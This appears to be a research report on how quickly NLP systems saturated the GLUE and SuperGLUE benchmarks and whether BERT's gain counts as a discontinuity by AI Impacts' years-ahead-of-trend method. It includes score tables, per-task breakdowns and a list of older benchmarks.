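| DeBERTa | June 2020 | as BERT, with separate position vectors | 1.5 billion in the version of January 2021 | 160 GB | whole network, fine-tuned |

Google's BERT built on earlier methods. In 2013, word2vec's "continuous bag of words" predicted a missing word from the words on both sides, ignoring their order. In 2015, Skip-Thought learned from neighbouring sentences, and Dai and Le fine-tuned a whole pretrained network. By May 2017, researchers were using language-model embeddings that depend on context. BERT's contribution was to train a deep transformer on both sides of a word at once, though Bowman's slides point to similar work that Alexei Baevski and colleagues were doing at the same time.

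Because the methods overlapped, the change has no single date, and a break in the scores is hard to locate. An ensemble of eleven models with ELMo held the top place on the SQuAD leaderboard on 17 November 2017, three months before the ELMo paper appeared and almost a year before BERT. A SQuAD trend line drawn at the end of 2017 would already have ended with a self-supervised contextual model. Unlabelled text was also in use earlier, since most leading systems after 2013 started from word2vec or GloVe vectors. Models also grew during this period, and GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT, released 23 months before it. Comparing scores from 2018 and 2020 therefore mixes the effect of a new training method with that of a much larger model.

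## How quickly did GLUE and SuperGLUE saturate?

The best GLUE score passed the human baseline on 6 June 2019, less than fourteen months after the suite's release. SuperGLUE took longer, about twenty months from its release in May 2019 to January 2021. But in the first six months after each suite's release, the best score covered 95% of the distance to the human baseline on SuperGLUE and about 61% on GLUE, so anyone following the leaderboards in late 2019 had good reason to think SuperGLUE was saturating faster.

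### GLUE's scores by date

The early GLUE scores come from the two benchmark papers by Wang and colleagues. In February 2019, *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) reported 82.7 for MT-DNN, a Microsoft system that starts from BERT and fine-tunes it on several labelled tasks at once. In May, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a human baseline of 87.1 and a leading score of 83.9. (The figure of 82.9 in one sentence of the paper is a misprint.) Microsoft (2019) then announced the system that passed the baseline. For later years, *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the leaderboard as of 1 January 2022, when the team's own system, Vega v1, ranked first.

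The last column of the table gives the share of the launch gap that each system closed:

share closed = (score − best launch score) ÷ (human baseline − best launch score).

For GLUE the gap is 87.1 − 70.0 = 17.1 points.

| Date | System | GLUE score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | best launch system, with ELMo | 70.0 | 0% |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 16% |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 61% |
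| 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 | 74% |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, later version | 83.9 | 81% |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, combined models | 87.6 | 103% |
| early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | 108% |
| October 2019 | T5 | 89.7 | 115% |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 | 122% |
| 1 January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 | 125% |

The largest gain was 7.7 points in four months, from GPT to BERT. The next largest was 3.7 points, by MT-DNN in the thirteen days to 6 June 2019.

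Papers use different starting scores for GLUE. Wang and colleagues tested seventeen systems for the launch. The best system trained separately on each task scored 66.5, and the best system trained on all nine tasks together scored 70.0. Both used ELMo and attention. The SuperGLUE paper measures BERT's gain from 66.5 and reports 13.7 points, while Nangia and Bowman measure it from 70.0 and report 10.5. The 70.0 score is the better starting point for a record of best scores.

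Even 70.0 probably understates what NLP researchers could do in April 2018. Wang and colleagues did not tune their systems for each task, and they warned that the single-task ones did not generally match the best results at the time. A rise measured from 70.0 therefore includes some catching up with existing specialised systems. The system that scored 70.0 also used ELMo. The same multi-task system with ordinary word embeddings scored 65.6, so 4.4 points of the gain from self-supervised pretraining came before the record begins.

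BERT's GLUE score is 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper and 80.5 elsewhere. The GLUE team revised the test set for the QNLI task, and BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new version. That adds about 0.2 to the nine-task average and may explain most of the difference.

### Which tasks produced the rise

The January 2022 GLUE leaderboard still listed the MT-DNN entry that had passed the human baseline, with its score on each task. The table compares this entry with the best system at GLUE's launch, BERT and the human baseline. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives the mean, as GLUE does in its overall average. The last column shows how much each task added to the overall score between April 2018 and June 2019.

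| Task | Launch | BERT | MT-DNN, June 2019 | Human baseline | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptability) | 33.6 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 3.9 |
| RTE (entailment, small) | 58.9 | 70.1 | 86.3 | 93.6 | 3.0 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 65.1 | 65.1 | 89.0 | 95.9 | 2.7 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 73.3 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 2.0 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 79.8 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 1.8 |
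| MNLI (entailment, large) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 1.5 |
| MRPC (news paraphrase) | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.5 | 83.6 | 1.1 |
| QQP (Quora paraphrase) | 73.7 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 0.7 |

CoLA, RTE and WNLI accounted for more than half of the rise. CoLA's share is large partly because it is scored by Matthews correlation, which tends to show larger gains than accuracy does.

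BERT beat the launch system by 4.5 to 26.9 points on every task except WNLI. MT-DNN's further seven-point overall gain over BERT was much more concentrated. RTE and WNLI, which have only 2,500 and 634 training examples, accounted for 63% of it. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, MT-DNN beat BERT by only about 1.4 points.

Researchers had found ways to make up for the shortage of labels in the small tasks. Nangia and Bowman suggest that MT-DNN did so well on RTE because it trained on all the sentence-pair tasks together, so its RTE classifier also benefited from MNLI's labels. For WNLI, Microsoft stopped treating the task as entailment and had the model compare the meaning of the pronoun with that of each noun it might stand for. Much of the final progress toward the human baseline therefore came from new ways of using labelled data and framing tasks, applied to an existing pretrained model.

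The date when models passed the human baseline on GLUE depends heavily on WNLI, a task with only 146 test questions. MT-DNN raised its WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0 by answering 35 more of them correctly. If WNLI scores had stayed at 65.1, MT-DNN's GLUE average would have been 84.9, more than two points below the human baseline. T5 would also have fallen short in October 2019, at 86.6, and DeBERTa would have passed in January 2021, at 87.5. The gains on WNLI therefore made the crossing between four and nineteen months earlier.

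The SuperGLUE paper reports that accuracy on RTE rose from about 56% to 86.3% in little more than a year. The 56% is a little low for a best starting score, since GLUE's launch table lists 58.9% for the top overall system and 59.2% for GenSen, a sentence encoder. Either way, systems went from slightly better than guessing to within about seven points of the annotators' score.

On the two paraphrase tasks, the launch system was already close to or above human scores. It scored 73.7 on Quora's question pairs, where Nangia and Bowman's annotators later scored 70.0. On the news paraphrases of MRPC it was 2.4 points below the annotators, and BERT was the first system in the table to pass them. MT-DNN overtook the human baseline by half a point overall, but its lead on Quora pairs alone added 1.3 points to its average, and Nangia and Bowman doubted that their instructions for that task matched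 its labels.

In June 2019, MT-DNN scored above the human annotators on four tasks (CoLA, QNLI and the two paraphrase tasks) and below them on five. Accounts differ on when models caught up with humans on the last tasks. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* presents T-NLRv5 as the first model to reach human parity on MNLI and RTE, which it calls the last two GLUE tasks left. Zhong and colleagues, however, say that Vega v1 was the first to exceed humans on SST-2 and WNLI.

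Most of the conflict comes from the difference between equalling a human score and beating it. On the leaderboard of January 2022, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, exactly matched the human scores on SST-2 and WNLI. Vega v1 beat them by 0.1 and 2.0 points, or about two of SST-2's 1,800 test sentences and three of WNLI's 146 questions. The claim that Vega v1 was the first to beat the human score on WNLI is doubtful anyway, because a version of DeBERTa on the same leaderboard also did so, with 96.6. By the start of 2022, each of the nine tasks had at least one system above the human baseline, but no single system was above it on all nine. Vega v1 was still behind on MNLI and RTE.

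### What happened to GLUE after June 2019

The best GLUE score rose 17.6 points in the fourteen months before it passed the human baseline and 3.7 points in the thirty-one months after. At the start of 2022, nineteen systems on the leaderboard scored above that baseline, and the top nine were within one point of each other.

The scores had stopped separating systems that differed greatly in size. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a page by the developers of a later MT-DNN, reports 89.9 for their model, which has 356 million parameters. T5 had scored 89.7 with 11 billion. (T5's entry later rose to 90.3.)

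Models were still improving when GLUE scores flattened, so GLUE had become a poor measure of progress. Between July and October 2019, the best GLUE score rose 1.3 points, from 88.4 to 89.7, while the best SuperGLUE score rose 4.3 points.

### SuperGLUE at its launch

Wang and colleagues measured four systems on SuperGLUE. Always choosing the most common answer scored 47.1, and a classifier on averaged GloVe vectors scored 44.3. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 when the team fine-tuned it on a large, related labelled dataset before the task itself. They used MNLI for the two entailment tasks and the yes-or-no questions, and SWAG for the cause-and-effect task. The human baseline was 89.8.

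The table gives the launch scores by task, again using the mean where a task has two metrics. "Best outside result" is the best published score the team knew of in May 2019, for tasks where a comparable score existed.

| Task | Most common answer | BERT | BERT, extra data | Best outside result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| CB | 35.1 | 79.7 | 87.6 | – | 97.4 |
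| COPA | 50.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 30.7 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 50.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | – | 80.0 |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | – | 100.0 |
| Average | 47.1 | 69.0 | 71.5 | – | 89.8 |

Two SuperGLUE tasks, WSC (pronouns) and COPA (cause and effect), account for 42% of the gap between the best system at launch and the human annotators. On WSC, BERT scored slightly lower than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

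As with GLUE, SuperGLUE's launch score understates the best results at the time. Replacing BERT's scores with outside results wherever those were higher raises the average from 71.5 to about 73.8 and narrows the gap to the human baseline from 18.3 points to about 16.

### SuperGLUE's scores by date

The scores for RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 in the next table come from the review *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2021). The scores for DeBERTa come from the paper on the model, *DeBERTa* (2021), which gives the leaderboard as of 6 January 2021. The gap here is 89.8 − 71.5 = 18.3 points.

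| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT, extra data | 71.5 | 0% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | 72% |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | 95% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, 32 examples, no fine-tuning | 71.8 | 2% |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 | 101% |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | 103% |

RoBERTa appeared less than three months after SuperGLUE, and T5 less than three months after RoBERTa. T5 initially scored 0.9 points below the annotators' 89.8. Google later retrained it and reached 89.4, but no system passed the annotators until the turn of 2021, about fifteen months after T5 first appeared. According to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, two systems, DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena, had done so by early January.

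Gruetzemacher and Paradice recall that RoBERTa's result led to speculation that the first 95% of the task had been easier than people thought and the last 5% would be far harder, as with self-driving cars. They thought T5 and GPT-3 had disproved this. The dates suggest otherwise, since the first 95% of the gap took less than six months to close and the last 5% took about fifteen. GPT-3 scored 17 points below T5, so it did not raise the record.

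Systems may simply have been nearing the highest score that the test's labels allow, so the slow finish doesn't show that the remaining questions needed some special ability. T5 was less than a point from the human baseline, and a gain as large as the one from RoBERTa to T5 would have carried the next system far past it. The scores after the crossing fit this explanation. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists ERNIE 3.0 at 90.6 in 2021 and Vega v2 at 91.3 in 2022, so the best score rose by only one point in the year or more after DeBERTa's combined result. CodeSOTA is a secondary source and has at least one error, since its chart of progress towards SuperGLUE's human baseline begins with BERT at 80.5, which is BERT's GLUE score.

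### Did SuperGLUE fall faster than GLUE?

The answer depends on whether one looks at the early gains or the crossing.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Best launch score | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Gap at launch | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| Closed after about 3 months | 16% (GPT) | 72% (RoBERTa) |
| Closed after about 6 months | 61% (BERT) | 95% (T5) |
| Closed after about 13 months | 81% (MT-DNN) | 95% or slightly more (T5) |
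| Human baseline passed after | 14 months | 20 months |

(Gruetzemacher and Paradice print June 2018 as the date when Microsoft passed GLUE's human baseline, but their own phrase "just over a year later" shows that they mean June 2019.)

Measured by time since release, SuperGLUE was ahead at every point until GLUE's leading models solved most of WNLI, a month before GLUE would otherwise have looked close to reaching the human baseline. If MT-DNN had made no progress on WNLI, the two benchmarks would have taken much more similar amounts of time to reach their human baselines, or SuperGLUE would have taken less.

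The two benchmarks were also released at different stages in the development of pretraining. ELMo was the strongest pretrained component tested in the GLUE paper, and GPT and BERT both appeared within six months of GLUE's release. When SuperGLUE came out, BERT was already seven months old, and XLNet, RoBERTa and T5 all followed within five months. SuperGLUE's early scores therefore measure how far researchers could improve on BERT with more text, longer training and larger models, which they did quickly in 2019.

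Comparing the same systems on both suites shows that SuperGLUE was the harder test, as its makers intended. BERT scored 6.6 points below the human annotators on GLUE and 20.8 below them on SuperGLUE. In October 2019, T5 scored 2.6 points above them on GLUE and 0.9 below them on SuperGLUE. But SuperGLUE added only about a year and a half to the period in which a suite of this kind could distinguish the best systems from the annotators.

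The team's rule of dropping tasks that were too easy for BERT may have made the early gains look larger. Bowman's lecture slides, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* (2020), specify that the team used BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions. A model's score on a task depends on both how hard the task is for models in general and the model's own weaknesses. Suppose a typical model scores 75 on each of two equally hard tasks, but BERT scores 65 on one and 85 on the other. A team looking for tasks that are hard for BERT keeps only the first. The next typical model scores 75 on it and seems to be a ten-point improvement, although it is no better than BERT across the two tasks.

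COPA looks like a case of this. When SuperGLUE came out, an outside system already scored 84.4 on it, against 70.6 for BERT. RoBERTa's gains over BERT are also consistent with such an effect, at 7.6 points on GLUE (where RoBERTa scored 88.1 on the 2022 leaderboard) and 15.6 on SuperGLUE. Part of that difference arises because a harder test leaves more room for gains. As a share of the points BERT missed, the gains are closer, at 39% on GLUE and 50% on SuperGLUE. These figures don't allow a clean estimate of the selection effect, but they suggest that it explains a modest part of SuperGLUE's early rise.

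### What the benchmark makers expected

Wang and colleagues judged GLUE to be beyond the models of 2018, which was true of the systems they had tested. They also expected that the tasks with little training data would eventually make it uncompetitive to train a separate model on each task with no outside knowledge. This happened within six months, when BERT beat the best launch system trained that way by more than 16 points.

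The SuperGLUE team were more specific. They expected the gaps between BERT and people to be "challenging to close" because the annotators had perfect scores on WSC and COPA and scores in the mid-to-high 90s on three other tasks. They expected significant progress to require substantive innovations in areas such as learning from few examples and self-supervised learning. Within three months RoBERTa closed 72% of the gap, using BERT's architecture, a simpler training objective and ten times as much text. Few people would call that a substantive innovation in method, so the forecast underestimated how much the existing kind of model could still improve with more thorough training.

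Wang and colleagues also predicted that the remaining gaps to human performance would be hard to close on the two tasks they carried over from GLUE. In mid-2019 the best systems scored 86.3% on RTE and 90.4% on WNLI, compared with human scores of 93.6% and 95.9%. Contrary to this forecast, T5 had closed 85% of the gap on RTE and about half of the gap on WNLI by October, with scores of 92.5% and 93.2%. The last point on RTE did prove hard to close, as no system passed the human score until T-NLRv5 reached 94.1% more than a year and a half later.

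In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman judged that the headroom left on GLUE as a whole was "quite limited" given the pace of progress, with the exception of WNLI. Some researchers had suggested that WNLI was broken. Nangia and Bowman disagreed because their annotators did very well on it, and they described such small datasets without simple cues as a serious blind spot for neural networks. Microsoft announced a score of 89.0 on WNLI two weeks after the date of their leaderboard figures.

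By 2020 Bowman had come to doubt the whole approach. In his slides he asked whether researchers' ability to build models was improving faster than their ability to build hard tests, and concluded that another benchmark in the style of GLUE did not seem possible any time soon. The alternatives he considered included keeping only questions that current models get wrong, but this risks rewarding models that are different without being better. Another was a very large test of hard questions, with at least 100,000 examples and human accuracy above 99%, so that it could still distinguish near-perfect systems. He thought this feasible but slow, expensive and risky. When DeBERTa passed the human baseline, Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond a small margin, and that he knew of no successor in the near term.

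### GPT-3 and testing without fine-tuning

Another of Bowman's options was to limit the number of training examples, which would have left much more room for improvement. In May 2020, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 solved examples of each task in the prompt. This was almost the same as BERT's 71.5 after fine-tuning on the full training sets and extra data, but 18 points below the annotators. T5 was by then within a point of them.

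GPT-3's scores also varied much more across tasks. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that BERT scored more than 45% higher than GPT-3 on one of the language tasks, while GPT-3 scored more than 30% higher than BERT on COPA, the causal reasoning task. BERT had 70.6 on COPA, so GPT-3 must have scored about 92. GPT-3 had never trained on COPA's 400 examples, yet it was well ahead of a fine-tuned BERT on one of the two tasks where BERT had trailed the annotators most.

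In mid-2020, therefore, fine-tuned models were close to saturating SuperGLUE, while models that learn a task from a prompt were far from it. The leaderboard record tracks only the best score by any method, so it doesn't show how fast prompted models were improving.

### Do models of 2025 and 2026 still report these suites?

Few developers still seem to report SuperGLUE scores. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks model scores, describes the benchmark as effectively retired since late 2022, when it says active competition ended. In May 2026 LLM Stats, another tracker, listed only one model under SuperGLUE, OpenAI's o1-mini, with 75.0, nearly ten points below RoBERTa's 2019 score. The most likely reason for the gap is that o1-mini answered from a prompt, like GPT-3, whereas RoBERTa had trained on the labelled examples of every task, so the two scores are not comparable. Both websites are secondary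 sources, and developers may have run the test without their scores being listed.

GLUE clearly separated the best systems only from April 2018 to about the middle of 2019, and SuperGLUE only from May 2019 to about the end of that year. A forecaster therefore needs other tests to measure the rate of progress before 2018 or to see whether it stayed high after 2020.

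## How is a jump told from a continued trend, and what does the test say about GLUE?

The usual test for a jump is to estimate how many years ahead of the earlier trend a new result arrived. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has applied this test to dozens of technologies. On GLUE's ordinary scale, it puts BERT about three to six years ahead, less than the ten years it requires for a substantial jump. Other scales give longer leads, and the earlier trend has to be estimated from a handful of scores.

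### Counting the years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses a series of record results. The past rate is the average yearly gain between an early record and the latest one before the new result. The size of the jump is then

years ahead = (new record − last record) ÷ past rate − years since the last record.

Subtracting the elapsed years means that a long standstill followed by a return to the old line doesn't count as a jump.

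Rick Korzekwa, a member of the group, works through an example in *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020). The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That much growth would have taken about 132 years at the old rate, but only two had passed, so the bridge was about 130 years ahead of trend.

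Several steps depend on judgement. The researchers decide which stretch of history counts as the trend and whether to treat it as a straight line or an exponential curve. They require at least two earlier points. They keep the same expected rate after one surprising result, but after two in a row they start a new, faster trend at the third point.

AI Impacts calls a lead of 10 to 100 years moderate and a lead of over 100 years large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, many lines fit them, so a new point that misses one of them is not very surprising.

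### What the survey of technologies found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends and measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and fifteen had one of a hundred years or more. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and these appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the best explosives went from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, which put them about 7,000 years ahead of trend.

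These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve (24%) seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, leaving about 8%. Sempere made these judgements quickly, mostly from Wikipedia articles.

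Neither of the survey's two AI trends had a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead in 2008 stands out on the graph. The closer precedent for BERT is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The earlier trend consisted of only two contests, which is too few to determine its shape.

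### A history for GLUE before 2018

GLUE lacks a history of scores, but Wang and colleagues tested several older methods alongside the newest ones. Dating each score to when its method appeared can provide a substitute for that history. The trend and calculations that follow are this report's own, based on those scores, and have not been published by Wang and colleagues or AI Impacts.

| Date | Method | Training | GLUE score |
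|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | averaged GloVe vectors | word counts in unlabelled text | 58.9 |
| June 2015 | Skip-Thought | predicting neighbouring sentences | 61.3 |
| May 2017 | InferSent | labelled entailment examples | 63.9 |
| April 2018 | GenSen | entailment labels, neighbouring sentences and grammar | 66.2 |
| April 2018 | best system with ELMo | contextual embeddings, then all nine tasks | 70.0 |

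(GenSen and ELMo came out within weeks of GLUE, so both have GLUE's release date here.)

BERT scored 80.5 in October 2018. If ELMo belongs to the old trend, the calculation is:

- Past rate: (70.0 − 58.9) ÷ 3.5 years = 3.2 points a year.
- BERT's gain since April 2018: 80.5 − 70.0 = 10.5 points.
- Years of progress at the old rate: 10.5 ÷ 3.2 = 3.3.
- Years ahead of trend: 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8.

If ELMo belongs to the turn to self-supervised pretraining, the old trend ends at GenSen:

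- Past rate: (66.2 − 58.9) ÷ 3.5 years = 2.1 points a year.
- BERT's gain since April 2018: 80.5 − 66.2 = 14.3 points.
- Years of progress at the old rate: 14.3 ÷ 2.1 = 6.9.
- Years ahead of trend: 6.9 − 0.5 = 6.4.

The first version measures how far BERT surpassed everything before it, including ELMo. ELMo was an early product of self-supervised pretraining, so the second version, which measures the effect of the turn as a whole, is closer to the question of whether that turn broke the trend. The boundary is blurry, though, because the "old" trend already includes GloVe and Skip-Thought, which also learned from unlabelled text.

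This blurring is common in the history of technology. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, observes that a famous advance often follows lesser-known ones that had already sped up progress, and that counting them can shrink or remove the apparent jump. Intense flash lamps, for example, preceded the laser. Korzekwa hadn't checked these patterns rigorously and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong.

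The method also compares each record with the one before it, and OpenAI's GPT came between ELMo and BERT, scoring 72.8 in June 2018. At the old rate of 3.2 points a year, GPT was 0.7 years ahead of trend and BERT added another 2.1. The 2.8-year lead in October 2018 therefore came from both models.

Neither lead reaches ten years, but this is weak evidence against a jump because GLUE scores cannot exceed 100. To lead by ten years in October 2018, BERT would have needed ten and a half years of progress beyond 70.0. At the faster of the two old rates, that is 33 points, which would give an impossible score of 103. At the slower rate, BERT would have needed 88, which is above the human baseline of 87.1. The ten-year threshold was designed for trends such as bridge spans, which can run for centuries and have no maximum.

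### Points, errors and odds

One way to deal with the maximum is to change the scale. The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, is

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A score of 50 has log-odds of 0. Going from 50 to 60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and going from 90 to 94 adds 0.55, so a four-point gain near the top counts for more than a ten-point gain in the middle. If the old trend continued as a straight line in points, it would pass 100 in late 2027. A straight line in log-odds approaches 100 without reaching it.

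The same calculation gives these leads for BERT on four scales, including the two that AI Impacts thought more plausible than raw error for AlexNet:

| Scale | ELMo in the old trend | ELMo in the turn |
|---|---|---|
| points (the same as raw error) | 2.8 years | 6.4 years |
| log-odds | 3.6 years | 7.9 years |
| logarithm of the error rate | 4.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6.5 years | 14.0 years |

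(The error rate here is 100 minus the GLUE score.)

Only one of the eight leads is longer than ten years. That lead would probably fail the "robust" condition, since the trend behind it has four points and the yearly gain between them varied from 1.4 to 3.6. If ELMo is counted as part of the old trend, BERT's leads are very close to AlexNet's, which were three, four and six years.

The scales give different results because they weight the last few points before a perfect score differently. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% and cutting it from 2% to 1% are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, but on a reciprocal scale the second step is twenty times as large.

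The choice of scale can change whether progress on GLUE appears to have sped up or slowed down after BERT. The best score rose at 21 points a year in the six months to October 2018 and at 10.5 points a year in the nine months after that, so progress in points halved. Progress slowed by about 28% in log-odds but sped up by about 30% in the reciprocal of the error rate.

Log-odds is the most reasonable of the four for GLUE, because it doesn't predict impossible scores and gives less weight to the last few errors than the reciprocal does. But it assumes a maximum score of 100, and the real ceiling is lower because some of GLUE's labels are wrong or debatable. With ELMo counted in the old trend, a ceiling of 93 would raise BERT's log-odds lead from 3.6 to 4.1 years. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this kind of correction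 for one of its tests by rescaling each score between the level expected from guessing and an estimated maximum.

### How far to trust the rebuilt trend

Five points are very few for fitting a trend. Epoch AI compares trend lines only when it has at least four or five points to fit each one. It also warns that one of its tests had limited power to detect a break because it had only about a year of results before the suspected change. The GLUE trend covers more time, but its points are no closer together.

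The older scores are also lower than the best systems of their years could have achieved. Averaging GloVe vectors discards word order, which some networks were already using in 2014. If the best system of October 2014 would have scored 62 instead of 58.9, the old rate falls to 2.3 points a year and BERT's lead grows from 2.8 to 4.1 years. But the launch systems trained on one task at a time also generally fell short of the best published results. If the best specialised systems would have averaged 73 in April 2018, BERT's lead shrinks from 2.8 to 1.4 years.

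The 70.0 comes from the final version of the GLUE paper. An earlier version gives 60.3 for its best system, also with ELMo, and 59.2 for GenSen. These averages are too low. The nine task scores printed beside them add up to 603.0 and 591.8, and the sums seem to have been divided by ten. Dividing by nine gives 67.0 and 65.8. If 67.0 was the best score a forecaster could have seen in April 2018, BERT was about five years ahead of the old trend, even when that trend includes ELMo.

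A more serious problem is that the GLUE average mixes accuracy with metrics such as CoLA's Matthews correlation, on which GenSen scored 1.4 in the earlier version of the paper and BERT scored 60.5. Without CoLA, BERT averages 83.0, and the earlier version's task scores give averages of 66.0 for the GloVe vectors and 73.8 for GenSen. BERT's lead then drops from 6.4 years to 3.6 if ELMo is counted as part of the turn, but hardly changes (2.9 years) if ELMo is counted in the old trend. Much of the six-year figure therefore comes from a single task, and three to four years is the safer estimate when scores are measured in points. The mixture is also a problem for log-odds, because the odds of an average that includes a correlation have no clear meaning.

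Finally, nobody could have drawn this trend at the time, because GLUE didn't exist when most of these methods came out. Korzekwa distinguishes how far a result lay off the trend as we now see it from how wrong a forecaster would have been with the information available then. The rebuilt trend is evidence only on the first question, and tests with real records from before 2018 are better evidence on the second.

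### Why a change of slope can matter more

After a change of slope, the lead over the old trend keeps growing. If the new rate is k times the old one, the lead grows each year by k − 1 years of progress at the old rate. A doubled rate would therefore match a three-year jump after three years and exceed it after that.

The best GLUE score rose 18.4 points between April 2018 and July 2019, or 14.7 points a year. If ELMo is counted as part of the old trend, that is nearly five times the old rate, or nearly seven times on the log-odds scale. Measured in points, the best score was 2.8 years ahead of the old trend when BERT appeared and 4.6 years ahead by July 2019.

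Extending the old trend from April 2018 would have put systems at the human baseline in September 2023 if the trend includes ELMo, or in April 2028 if it doesn't. Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the baseline in June 2019. AI Impacts' rule of starting a new trend at the third fast point would have given a much closer forecast. The first two fast results were GPT and BERT, and the third was MT-DNN's score of 82.7 in February 2019. By then the best score had risen 12.7 points in ten months and was 4.4 points below the baseline. At that pace, systems would have reached the baseline in mid-June 2019. The match is partly luck, because the crossing depended on a late breakthrough on one small task, but the old trend would have been wrong by at least four years.

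In the survey of technologies, Grace also counts 15 trends out of 38 in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow. Land speed records show that the rate can also change enormously without a large jump. No record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history, yet the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet cars.

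More recent AI progress also shows both a jump and a steeper trend. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models, did best on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward. A forecast based on the old rate would fall short by about 7 more points each year.

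It is hard to tell from GLUE whether the faster rate lasted, because scores soon neared the maximum. By January 2022, when the best score was 91.3, the lead over the old trend line, measured in points, had shrunk from 4.6 years to 3.0. In log-odds, progress averaged 0.14 a year before GLUE's release, 0.95 a year over the next fifteen months, and 0.13 a year from July 2019 to January 2022. Taken at face value, that is a jump of about seven years followed by a return to the old pace. But wrong labels would slow the scores near the top in the same way even if the models kept improving quickly.

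## What do benchmarks with longer histories show?

The effect of the turn to self-supervised pretraining ranges from negligible to very large on tests with records from before 2018. Systems did little better than guessing on the Winograd pronoun puzzles for about seven years, then reached 90% within a year and a half. On sentence inference, BERT scored almost exactly what the earlier trend implied. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, scores were already rising so fast that BERT was at most six months ahead of the trend. Progress sped up on name recognition and much more on coreference.

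### The six tests and why these six

| Test | What the system does | Year it began | Labelled examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | finds names of people, places, organisations and other entities in Reuters news | 2003 | about 14,000 sentences | F1 |
| OntoNotes coreference | groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing | 2012 | about 2,800 documents | mean of three F1 scores |
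| SNLI | decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | 2015 | about 550,000 pairs | accuracy |
| SQuAD | finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph | 2016 (version 1.1), 2018 (version 2.0) | over 100,000 questions | F1 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | works out which noun a pronoun stands for | 2011 | none | accuracy |
| Aristo on school science exams | answers multiple-choice questions | 2014 | about 4,000 questions | accuracy |

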